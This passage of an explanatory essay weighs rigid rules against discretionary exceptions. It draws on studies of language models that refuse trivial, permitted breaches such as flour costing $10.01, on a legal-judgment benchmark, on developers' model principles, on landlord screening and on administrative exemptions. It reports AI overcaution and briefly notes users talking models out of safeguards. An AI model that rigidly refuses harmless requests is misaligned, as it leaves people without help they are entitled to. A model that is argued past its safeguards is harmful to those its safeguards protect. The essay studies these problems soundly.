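| Pizza delivery only within 10 miles | The customer lives 10.01 miles away | 59.6% |
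| Pizza delivery only within 10 miles | The customer lives 25 miles away | 9.4% |

Refusing the torn shirt defeats the rule's purpose if the company only wants to avoid paying for damage that customers cause. The food stamp limit may serve its purpose of getting help to the poorest families first, but it is harsh on a family with $151, which might have to wait up to 45 days.

The models nearly always refused, even when the breach was tiny. People were significantly more willing to make an exception than OpenAI's models in all 60 versions, than Anthropic's Claude models in 58, than Meta's Llama models in 55 and than Google's Gemini models in 48.

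The researchers accepted only "yes" or "no", which left out the most sensible response to the flour problem, phoning the friend. In a later test, GPT-4o refused to buy the flour but proposed telling the friend about the price, and this still counted as a refusal. Some of the measured rigidity may therefore be a reasonable preference for asking whoever set the rule. That preference would not excuse leaving an unconscious person on the pavement, because there is no time to ask.

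The cases also leave out whether the decision-maker has authority to make an exception. A shop assistant may be allowed to refund a torn shirt, but a welfare counsellor who sends food stamps to a family over the limit may be breaking the law.

### Prompts about ethics and reasoning

DiSorbo and colleagues then told some of the models to decide by one of three ethical theories. GPT-4o refused to buy the flour for $10.01 under all three. Under consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, it predicted that the friend might be upset. Under deontology, which is based on duties, it cited a duty to follow the friend's instruction. Under virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, it cited trustworthiness.

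None of these theories shows how much the friend would mind paying an extra cent. GPT-4o treated the limit as strict each time, so changing the theory changed only its explanation. With virtue ethics, its refusal rate still differed significantly from people's in all but two of the versions the researchers could compare.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped slightly. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini apply the policy, analyse the exception and reach a tentative conclusion at each step. They measured the gap between the model's refusal rate and people's for each version, and step-by-step reasoning reduced the average gap from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

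### Training on people's reasons

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, worked much better. DiSorbo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on their participants' answers, using either only the "yes" or "no" or that plus the person's explanation. Answers with explanations averaged about 18 words. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the models' refusal rates and people's.

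| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o learned more from 50 answers with explanations than from 303 without them. The researchers conclude that a model needs to learn how people decide, not just what they decide. But Gemini did slightly better without explanations, so this conclusion may not hold for every model. The GPT-4o comparison is also uneven because OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for most of the scenarios, leaving four for the answers without explanations and five for those with them.

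The models applied what they learned to new situations. A model trained only on the flour case also moved closer to people's answers about shirts and pizza. It could have done this just by refusing less often, so the researchers compared the models' refusals with people's after shuffling the six versions of each scenario into every possible order. The refusals matched best in the true order, which suggests that the models had learned to distinguish small breaches from large ones.

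Part of the improvement may come from randomness, which the researchers switched off in most of the original models but left on in the fine-tuned ones. About 40 per cent of people refused to deliver the pizza to the customer who lived 10.01 miles away. A model that always delivered it would agree with the majority, yet the gap between its refusal rate and people's would be 40 points. It could close the gap by refusing four in ten identical customers at random, but that would be unfair to those customers. Even with randomness off, models trained on answers alone refused only 54 per cent (GPT-4o) and 62 per cent (Gemini) of requests overall, so fine-tuning did make them more flexible.

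A model that matches people's judgments also reproduces their mistakes. In one scenario, an airline customer with an unchangeable ticket wants to fly home early to say goodbye to his father, who is leaving for a hospice in one version and a music festival in another. Concern for a dying parent is a good reason to bend an airline's rule, but sympathy can mislead people, as it did in Katz's experiments on littering. The participants were American online workers, and the researchers acknowledge that professionals might follow a policy more closely.

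### Separating a rule from its intent

Fine-tuning requires examples and computing power, whereas anyone can write a prompt. Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, proposed one that makes a model work through four steps. Khan illustrates them with an employee's laptop that costs $1,501.50 when the budget is $1,500:

1. Separate the goal from the rule. The goal is to equip a new employee, and the rule is the budget.
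2. Classify the rule as a hard constraint, which protects something like safety or legality, or a soft guideline, such as a preference or a budget.
3. Compare the harm of following the rule with the harm of breaking it. Here the employee may be unable to start work properly, while the company would lose $1.50.
4. Decide and give reasons.

GPT-4o refused to buy the laptop when Khan simply asked it and when he told it to think step by step, but it bought the laptop with the new prompt. Across 20 scenarios, it gave the answer Khan considered right 19 times with the new prompt, 16 times with the plain question, and 15 times with step-by-step reasoning.

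A difference of three scenarios could easily be due to chance. Khan also wrote the scenarios and chose the right answers himself. Each scenario pitted a rule against common sense, so a model that broke every rule would probably have scored well too. DiSorbo and colleagues' test is better in this respect, because it includes requests that most people refused, such as delivering a pizza 25 miles away.

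Khan's scoring counted only one answer as wrong, and that answer is the best sign that the prompt does more than encourage rule-breaking. A user asked a home assistant to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. Khan had marked "yes" as correct, but the model classified the safety rule as a hard constraint and refused. Khan later came to see the refusal as the better answer.

The second step largely determines the result, and the model has to take it without knowing why someone set the rule. A budget of $1,500 might be a rough guide, or it might be the most the buyer has legal authority to spend. The model can't tell which from the price, but the finance department could tell it.

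### Between rigidity and unsupported discretion

*JusticeAxis*, the benchmark from October 2026, tests for two mistakes: applying the law too rigidly and departing from it without legal support. It contains 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images and written evidence. Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. One gives the court's actual decision, one applies the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one relies on the story of the case and unsupported legal grounds.

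An AI system receives the evidence, possible statutes and comparable precedents, but not the charge or the outcome. It has to choose a charge, a type of outcome and a sentence, and explain its choices. The benchmark then finds which of the three written judgments has the most similar outcome, comparing sentences more by ratio than by difference. Suppose the court imposed 12 months in prison, the rigid judgment imposed 36 months and the unsupported judgment imposed 3 months. A system that imposes 20 months is closest to the court, but one that imposes 24 months counts as rigid, because 24 is twice 12 and 36 is only 1.5 times 24.

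The table shows each system's results on the 128 evaluation cases. The first three systems are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the next four are commercial.

| System | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
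| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with JusticeAgent | 85.2% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| The same without contextual skills | 82.0% | 10.9% | 7.0% |

The commercial models made far fewer unsupported judgments than the open-weight models but were no less rigid overall. Rigid judgments therefore made up most of their remaining mistakes, including seven of GPT-5.6's eight. The researchers conclude that weaker models tend to rely on unsupported grounds and stronger ones tend to be rigid, but this is true only of the mix of mistakes each group made.

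The researchers built JusticeAgent to improve a model's judgments. It splits the offence into its legal elements, such as an injury and its seriousness, and assigns an AI agent to gather evidence on each. Another agent then acts as judge. It may rely only on facts the first agents established, and must link each element of the offence to a finding.

The judge also receives "contextual skills", which are notes on how courts have tended to respond to particular circumstances. The system draws these notes from its earlier attempts at other cases and keeps a note only once repeated checks suggest it is reliable.

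Removing these skills raised the number of rigid judgments JusticeAgent made from 12 to 14 and the number of unsupported ones from seven to nine, which doesn't support the shift towards rigidity that *JusticeAxis* reports. The average of four accuracy measures fell by 4.5 points, compared with 10.2 when the researchers removed the element-by-element record of the facts. JusticeAgent therefore seems to depend more on careful fact-finding than on its notes on circumstances.

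*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) reviews techniques such as document retrieval and teams of AI agents, and concludes that they help with narrow legal problems but not with tasks that need discretion and reasons a court could defend. The review did not test any systems. GPT-5.6's results suggest that newer models can handle more discretion than Linna and Linna expected, at least if success means agreeing with a court.

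The benchmark defines success as matching the outcome the court recorded. If a court was unduly harsh, a model that showed justified mercy might even count as relying on unsupported grounds. A benchmark built the same way from Dutch court rulings on childcare benefits before October 2019 would have treated the €10,000 demand as correct.

### Fixed limits in developers' principles

Companies that train general-purpose models cannot write a rule for every request. Anthropic uses a long document, *Claude's Constitution*, in training to try to shape its Claude models. The company says it wants Claude to act well in situations that rules "might fail to anticipate", so most of the document describes considerations to weigh. Anthropic compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use judgement instead of "following rigid checklists".

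The constitution also lists a few hard constraints, things Claude should never do. One example in Anthropic's summary is giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes a passage that gives the main reason for such limits: "we worry that our efforts to give Claude good enough ethical values will fail". Schauer similarly argued that rules in general protect the public from a decision-maker's mistakes.

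OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it last updated on 29 October 2026. A model must follow some of the spec's rules whatever anyone other than OpenAI tells it. Users can explicitly override others, and the weakest are defaults that a model may drop when the context suggests the user wants something else. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement where their instructions don't cover a case, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

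Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new text on two ways a model can fail its users. A model that follows instructions only literally fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate", which is almost exactly Aristotle's complaint about general laws. A model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, but should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

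A model can often check with the person who set a rule, whereas Aristotle's judge had to work out what an absent lawgiver would have wanted. If the model can reach the friend who set the $10 limit, a short message would settle whether it can spend more, so it wouldn't have to refuse or guess.

Companies can change the hard rules that their users cannot override. The October update, for example, moved a principle about controlling and communicating side effects from the level that users cannot override to one that they can. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases.

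Anthropic says on the constitution's web page that its models may not live up to the document, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares this way of guiding models with theories of how judges should decide cases. Judges look for patterns in earlier decisions, as models do in their training data. If several answers fit those patterns equally well, both judges and models need values to choose between them.

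Caputo links Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought judges should interpret the law in light of the principles that best justify it. He links methods that teach a model through decided cases to Cass Sunstein's account of legal reasoning as analogy, in which people can agree that one case resembles another without agreeing on a general theory. He wants developers to combine principles and cases, as courts do.

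Fine-tuning on explained answers is close to the second approach. GPT-4o learned from 50 people's decisions about a bag of flour, each with a few words of reasoning, and applied some of what it learned to decisions about shirts. But unlike courts, which have to reconcile a new decision with earlier ones, the 50 people answered separately and did not have to agree.

### Talking a model into a bad exception

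The main objection to flexible models is that people will talk them into exceptions they should not make. Anyone can claim that a shirt arrived torn or that a parent is dying. The torn-shirt case gives the reason for the damage as fact, but a real company would have only the customer's word for it.

Suppose 100 customers receive torn $20 shirts and another ten tear their own and lie about it. Refusing everyone costs the honest customers $2,000, while believing everyone costs the company only $200 in false claims. If word spreads that the company's model accepts this story and 150 people lie, the company would pay $3,000 on false claims. A dishonest customer may also fool a human assistant, but the next assistant might be more suspicious. If one model answers every customer, a story that works once will probably work again.

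The company could ask for a photograph taken on delivery. If that stopped 120 of the 150 liars but also ten of the honest customers, the total loss would fall to $800. Similarly, the judge in JusticeAgent may rely on a fact only if another agent has found evidence for it. Requiring evidence makes lying harder, though a photograph can be fake and some honest people have no proof.

Evidence is less useful against someone who argues about the rule itself. With Khan's prompt, a user could insist that a safety rule is only a guideline, and the model would have to judge whether that is true. Anthropic's hard constraints leave less room for this because the company chose them in advance and allows no exceptions. Such limits will sometimes give a bad result too, which is worth accepting in order to refuse every request for help with a bioweapon, but not to enforce a $10 budget, where the same strictness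 would achieve very little.

Someone could also persuade a model that its actions have no real consequences. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, and users cannot override this rule.

When the stakes are too high to trust the model but the rule still seems wrong, the model can pass the case to an official. Someone with a false story would then have to convince the official as well, but honest people would wait longer for relief.

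Rigid models are also open to manipulation. Henry Smith describes opportunists who obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, and a model that considers only the wording has no reason to stop them. Considering the purpose can justify refusing such people as well as helping those whom a rule fits badly. DiSorbo and colleagues tested only whether models would relax a rule for someone who had broken it, so they did not measure whether considering purpose helps models refuse opportunists.

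The researchers didn't measure the danger either. They gave each model a single request, and they acknowledge that models can behave differently in a longer conversation, where a user may talk them out of their safeguards. To test whether fine-tuning makes this easier, researchers could have people press the original and fine-tuned models for refunds, some with true stories and some with false ones, and compare how many true and false stories each model accepts.

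## Keeping exceptions consistent and available to everyone

When an official grants someone an exception, other people are often in the same position. If they don't get the exception too, it looks like a favour, but if they all get it, it has become a new rule, which will fit some people badly in turn.

### Exceptions by category

American landlords commonly check applicants' credit reports, criminal records and past evictions. Few can afford to wait for tenants with perfect records, because an empty flat earns nothing. In *Exceptions in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), Barbara Kiviat, Sara Sternberg Greene and Hesu Yoon studied which blemishes landlords overlook. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they interviewed 88 people involved in letting decisions in Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California, from small owners to senior executives.

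Small landlords mostly decided case by case. If a report showed a missed payment or a repossessed car, they might phone the applicant to ask what had happened. Large landlords more often used screening software that applied the same rules to everyone. They made exceptions too, but had to write them into the software before anyone applied. Kiviat describes these as exceptions for "one category of person at a time".

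Both large and small landlords often ignored medical and student debt but took credit-card debt seriously as a sign of irresponsibility. In Duke Law's *Professor Sara Sternberg Greene discusses the impact of negative records* (2025), Greene points out that people often put the costs of a medical emergency on a credit card. When some screening companies told large landlords that medical debt helped predict missed rent, the landlords still left it out. They were excusing people they considered blameless, even though this made their screening somewhat less accurate.

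Software can make an exception only for a category that appears in its data. As Jotwell explains in a review of the study, large landlords had to overlook a type of blemish either every time or never. They would not overlook every eviction, so tenants who were not to blame for their evictions got no exception. According to an abstract of an earlier version, in NYU Furman Center's *Furman Center Spring Speaker Series* (2024), algorithms help only applicants whose circumstances are both culturally familiar and visible in the records.

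One large landlord turned away an applicant with two children whose debts followed an abusive relationship. The landlord's employee sympathised but believed that fair housing law, which bans discrimination, required the same screening for everybody. Greene, Kiviat and Yoon found in *Getting to Home* that landlords broadly agreed about which records were forgivable but disagreed about what fair and lawful treatment meant. A small landlord might have accepted her, but only if she was willing to tell a stranger about the abuse and the stranger believed her.

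Built-in exceptions help even people who never ask for one. An applicant with medical debt, for example, does not need to know that the landlord ignores it. However, the interviews record how landlords explain their choices, not how many applicants they accept under each approach.

### Avoiding the machine

Money and status can also get people individual treatment. Lévesque's *Analog Privilege* is named for the "unearned ability to bypass AI" and deal with human beings instead. She distinguishes systems that help people, where being shut out leaves someone worse off, from systems that control or punish them, where being able to opt out is an advantage most people lack. On social media, for example, human reviewers look at some prominent users' posts, while automated moderation takes down harmless posts by ordinary users.

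In another of her examples, software that predicts child abuse may treat a family's use of publicly funded mental health care as a sign of risk, while a richer family that pays a private therapist for the same condition does not appear in the data. Nobody has granted the richer family an exception, so stricter rules about exceptions would not help. The agency would have to stop using the information about publicly funded care or give it less weight.

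Lévesque accepts Cen and Raghavan's argument that atypical people sometimes need an exemption from a data-driven process, but she objects to exemptions that depend on power. She also acknowledges that human treatment can be worse, citing a study that found American agencies investigated 53 per cent of Black families for child abuse or neglect, compared with 28 per cent of white families.

### People who do not ask

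Many people never seek an exception because they do not know they can. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan describe the burdens of dealing with a government office, which include finding out what it offers, completing its paperwork and coping with the stress or stigma. These burdens are especially heavy for people seeking exceptions. A benefit has a name and a form, but someone whom a rule fits badly may not know which rule applied to them, let alone that an official could set it aside.

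Suppose a rule gives the wrong result for 1,000 people, and only 300 of them know they can ask for relief. Half of those 300 ask, and reviewers help 120 of them. Perfect reviewers would help only 30 more. If the other 700 also knew, and asked and succeeded at the same rates, another 280 would get relief.

Better letters can help more people claim benefits. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli reported in 2015 on an experiment with 35,050 American taxpayers who had not claimed a tax credit for low earners, even after a first reminder. A second letter led many of them to claim it, and simpler letters that showed how much money was available worked better. Trying to reassure people about stigma or audits did not improve the response.

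When a reviewer finds that a rule led to the wrong decision about one person, the institution can search its records for others in the same situation and correct their cases without waiting for them to complain. This works only if the records contain the relevant facts. A landlord's records won't identify every applicant who has left an abusive partner, for example, but the landlord can tell all applicants that it will consider such circumstances and what evidence it accepts.

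### Reasons, records and precedent

Giving a reason for an exception makes it harder for an official to refuse the next person to whom the same reason applies. Schauer pointed out in a 1995 article that a reason is usually more general than the decision it supports. If a landlord accepts a tenant despite an eviction, and gives as his reason that her previous landlord had sold the building, he has in effect said that such evictions don't matter. He would have more trouble putting in writing that he accepted her because he liked her.

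If the institution publishes its reasons, other people can learn that relief is available and compare their cases with earlier ones. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommends this in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017). It says agencies should treat similar parties alike unless there are extenuating circumstances, and should publish written explanations as far as privacy and other concerns allow. It also suggests explaining a few representative cases to show what is likely to qualify.

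Precedent makes this consistency mandatory, as it gradually did in the Court of Chancery. An official bound by precedent must either grant the next similar request or identify a relevant difference. This protects people with no influence, but it also gives the official a reason to refuse the first deserving request, since granting it may commit the institution to granting hundreds more. Precedent can also lead officials to repeat a mistaken exception. Institutions can limit both risks by stating which facts an exception depends on and by letting a senior body openly overrule a bad precedent.

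### When an exception should become a rule

If officials keep granting the same exception, they repeat the same work. The legal economist Louis Kaplow's cost analysis in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) helps to decide when they should write a rule instead. Kaplow defines a rule as a law that gets its content before people act, and a standard as one that gets its content afterwards, when someone judges what they did. A list of chemicals that factories may not release into rivers is a rule, while a ban on releasing "hazardous" chemicals is a standard, because a court has to decide which chemicals count.

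Drafting a rule costs more at the outset, while a standard costs more each time someone applies it. Considering only these costs, a rule is cheaper when:

number of cases × (cost of judging each case − cost of applying the rule to it) > cost of drafting the rule

Suppose a welfare office spends £150 judging each request for an exception individually. Writing the exception into its rules would cost £60,000, after which each case would cost £30. The office would save £120 per case, so it would recover the £60,000 after 500 cases. That would take six months if 1,000 similar requests arrived each year, but a century if only five did, in which case the office should keep judging them individually.

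The new rule may also lead to more mistakes than individual assessment would. If it leads to the wrong decision in an extra 5 per cent of cases, and each mistake does £1,000 of harm, the average harm rises by £50 per case. That reduces the saving to £70 per case, so the office needs about 860 cases to recover the cost of drafting.

Individual judgement is not always more precise than a rule, though. Kaplow (1997) points out in *General Characteristics of Rules* that nobody applying a standard has unlimited time to consider the relevant facts. A detailed tax code distinguishes more situations than a jury would if simply asked how much tax a person should pay. A written exception with ten well-chosen conditions may likewise fit people better than the judgement of a reviewer who has five minutes for each file.

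Kaplow mostly studied laws that try to change behaviour, where precision achieves little if people never learn the details. He thinks precision matters more in individual decisions about eligibility for benefits, because the result directly affects what happens next, and people's knowledge of the law may matter less. Knowledge matters less if the office applies an exception automatically, but someone who has to request it still needs to know it exists.

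### When exceptions replace the rule

In the 1970s, the US Department of Energy controlled oil prices and supplies, and its Office of Hearings and Appeals could excuse companies from the rules. The department relied so heavily on these exceptions that they sometimes became its policy. Schuck, a Yale law professor, studied this in *When the Exception Becomes the Rule* (1984), which the Cato Institute's *Dispensing Justice at DOE* summarises.

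Petrol stations received a monthly allocation based on what they had bought in the same month of 1972. A station in a town that had doubled in size since then would need an exception to get enough fuel. The office kept up with applications until Iranian oil supplies stopped. Applications then rose sharply, and the backlog grew from 926 cases in January 1979 to nearly 10,000 by September. By Kaplow's reasoning, a more recent base year would have been a better remedy than individual exceptions, because many stations had the same problem for the same reason.

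A government programme made oil refineries with access to cheap, price-controlled oil pay those that had to buy at market prices. Some small refineries struggled to pay, and the office excused them one at a time, developing its standards as it went. Schuck found that it treated similar companies differently, and even the same company differently over time. Congress then authorised a blanket exemption for small refineries in late 1975, as the court recounted in *OKC Corp. v. Department of Energy*. Schuck thought case-by-case relief may still have reduced the pressure on Congress for a more systematic policy.

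An exception for one company can also harm its competitors. The oil companies Union and Ashland won relief in 1979, although rivals said the two had expanded too fast without securing enough oil. The rivals also complained that they had too little chance to challenge the companies' claims. Schuck recommended notifying competitors earlier, giving them access to evidence and restricting private contact between officials and applicants. He also warned that officials who see only one case at a time can get a distorted picture of the whole industry.

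But exceptions can lead to better rules. When competitors objected to a subsidy that helped the oil company Sohio, the office had no power to abolish the subsidy and instead ordered Sohio to pay $14 million into a special account. Schuck interpreted the order as a way to make the department act. The department changed the rule two months later.

Small refineries still seek exceptions, now from a requirement to blend renewable fuel into petrol and diesel or buy credits from companies that do. The law offers relief for "disproportionate economic hardship" but does not define the term. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *August 3, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) describes how the agency's approach has changed. In some decisions before 2016, a refinery had to show both an unusual burden and a threat to its business. Later, the agency granted full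 exemptions to some refineries that showed only the burden. In 2022 it refused 105 petitions, reasoning that every refinery could pass the cost on to customers. A refinery with the same burden could therefore have been refused, then exempted, then refused again, depending on the year.

Courts overturned the 2022 refusals, and one found that the evidence did not show that the refineries had recovered their costs. That kind of challenge was possible because the agency had published its reasoning. In August 2025, the agency decided 175 petitions under a new approach, but the reasons specific to each refinery remain secret because the companies say those reasons contain confidential business information. A refinery that gets a 50 per cent exemption therefore cannot easily tell why another got a full one.

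Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters warn in *Unrules* (2021) that too much freedom to grant such exemptions can give businesses undue influence over the law. A system of exceptions that depends on applications may help those who need it least, because large companies can pay lawyers to apply every year and a person refused a flat usually cannot.

### Teaching a model from its overrides

An institution that uses a learned rule can log each time a reviewer overrides it. Each entry should contain the model's prediction and version, the reviewer's decision, the new facts and the reason for the override. If many entries give the same reason, developers can build that exception into the rule by adding the missing information to the model's inputs and retraining it.

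The reason recorded for an exception has to show whether the reviewer was correcting a factual error or an overly harsh penalty. Suppose a reviewer cancels a claimant's debt because she was caring for her dying mother when she hid some income. If the log records only "debt cancelled", a model retrained on it may wrongly classify her income as correctly reported. The reviewer should record that the model was right about her income but the penalty was too harsh. The institution can then decide whether to change the penalty, which retraining cannot settle.

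Even an accurate log of exception decisions covers a biased sample. It includes people who knew how to appeal, had documents or told a persuasive story, and it leaves out similar people who gave up. It also includes the reviewers' mistakes, and there can be many. A model trained to imitate these decisions may learn who is good at obtaining exceptions instead of who deserves them.

Training on outcomes instead is difficult because a bank never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. If the bank approves only the seasonal workers with the best references and they repay, it still learns little about whether the others would have.

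A bank can learn how often its model wrongly refuses people by lending to a small random sample of those the model would refuse, though it may lose money on them. Courts cannot so easily release defendants at random when someone else might get hurt. A welfare office can more easily check decisions that depend on what somebody earned, because it can look at pay records even after it has stopped the benefit.

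### One cycle with an irregular income

Suppose Leila works in a hotel from May to September and claims a benefit for the rest of the year. The benefits agency's model receives only the income that claimants declare and their total earnings for the year. It has learned that people who declare no income while on benefits but have substantial yearly earnings are usually hiding income. It therefore suspends Leila's payments, repeating the mistake behind Robodebt's averaging.

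The model suspends payments to 1,000 people for this reason. Leila appeals with her payslips, and a reviewer restores her payments, but most of the others do not appeal.

| | Declared income correctly | Hid income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Appealed | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Won the appeal | 90 | 6 | 96 |
| Did not appeal | 300 | 540 | 840 |

Retraining on the wrong records could make the model worse. The true share of honest people among these cases is 40 per cent. If the agency uses only the appeals, 60 per cent appear honest, so the model would learn to pay everyone, including the 600 who hid income. If it uses all 1,000 cases and assumes that anyone who did not appeal hid income, fewer than 10 per cent appear honest, so the model would go on suspending everyone, with over 90 per cent confidence.

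To find this out, the agency checks the pay records of 200 people chosen at random from the 840 who did not appeal. About 71 of them declared their income correctly, which suggests that about 300 of the 840 did. The agency can restore payments to the 71 immediately and start checking the 640 people not in the sample.

However, the model cannot identify which people are honest from a better estimate alone. According to the reviewers' notes, most successful appeals mention payslips that show months without work, which suggests the model lacks this information. The agency could collect it through fortnightly pay records from employers.

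Suppose this costs £60,000 and saves £120 on each of 160 appeals a year. On those savings alone, it would pay for itself in just over three years. But the current system also leaves 310 honest people suspended each year, the 300 who did not appeal and the ten who lost. If each wrongful suspension does £500 of harm, that is another £155,000 a year. An agency that counts only the savings on appeals will therefore be too slow to fix its rule.

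With the new data, the retrained model wrongly suspends 70 people instead of 400. Forty of the 70 are self-employed, so no employer reports their pay. The old model classified the other 30 correctly. One is a cleaner whose employer paid her two months' wages at once. The old model didn't suspend her because her yearly pay matched what she had declared, but the new one does because her pay in one fortnight was far more than she declared for it.

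Before introducing the new model, the agency can run it on the 96 successful appeals and investigate any case where the model's decision differs from the reviewers'. This works somewhat like precedent, protecting Leila from having to win the same argument twice. It should also reveal some of the reviewers' six mistakes. But it cannot reveal the cleaner's problem, because nobody with a similar problem has appealed. The agency can find people like her only if it keeps checking random samples of the new model's suspensions and tells everyone it suspends how to challenge the decision.
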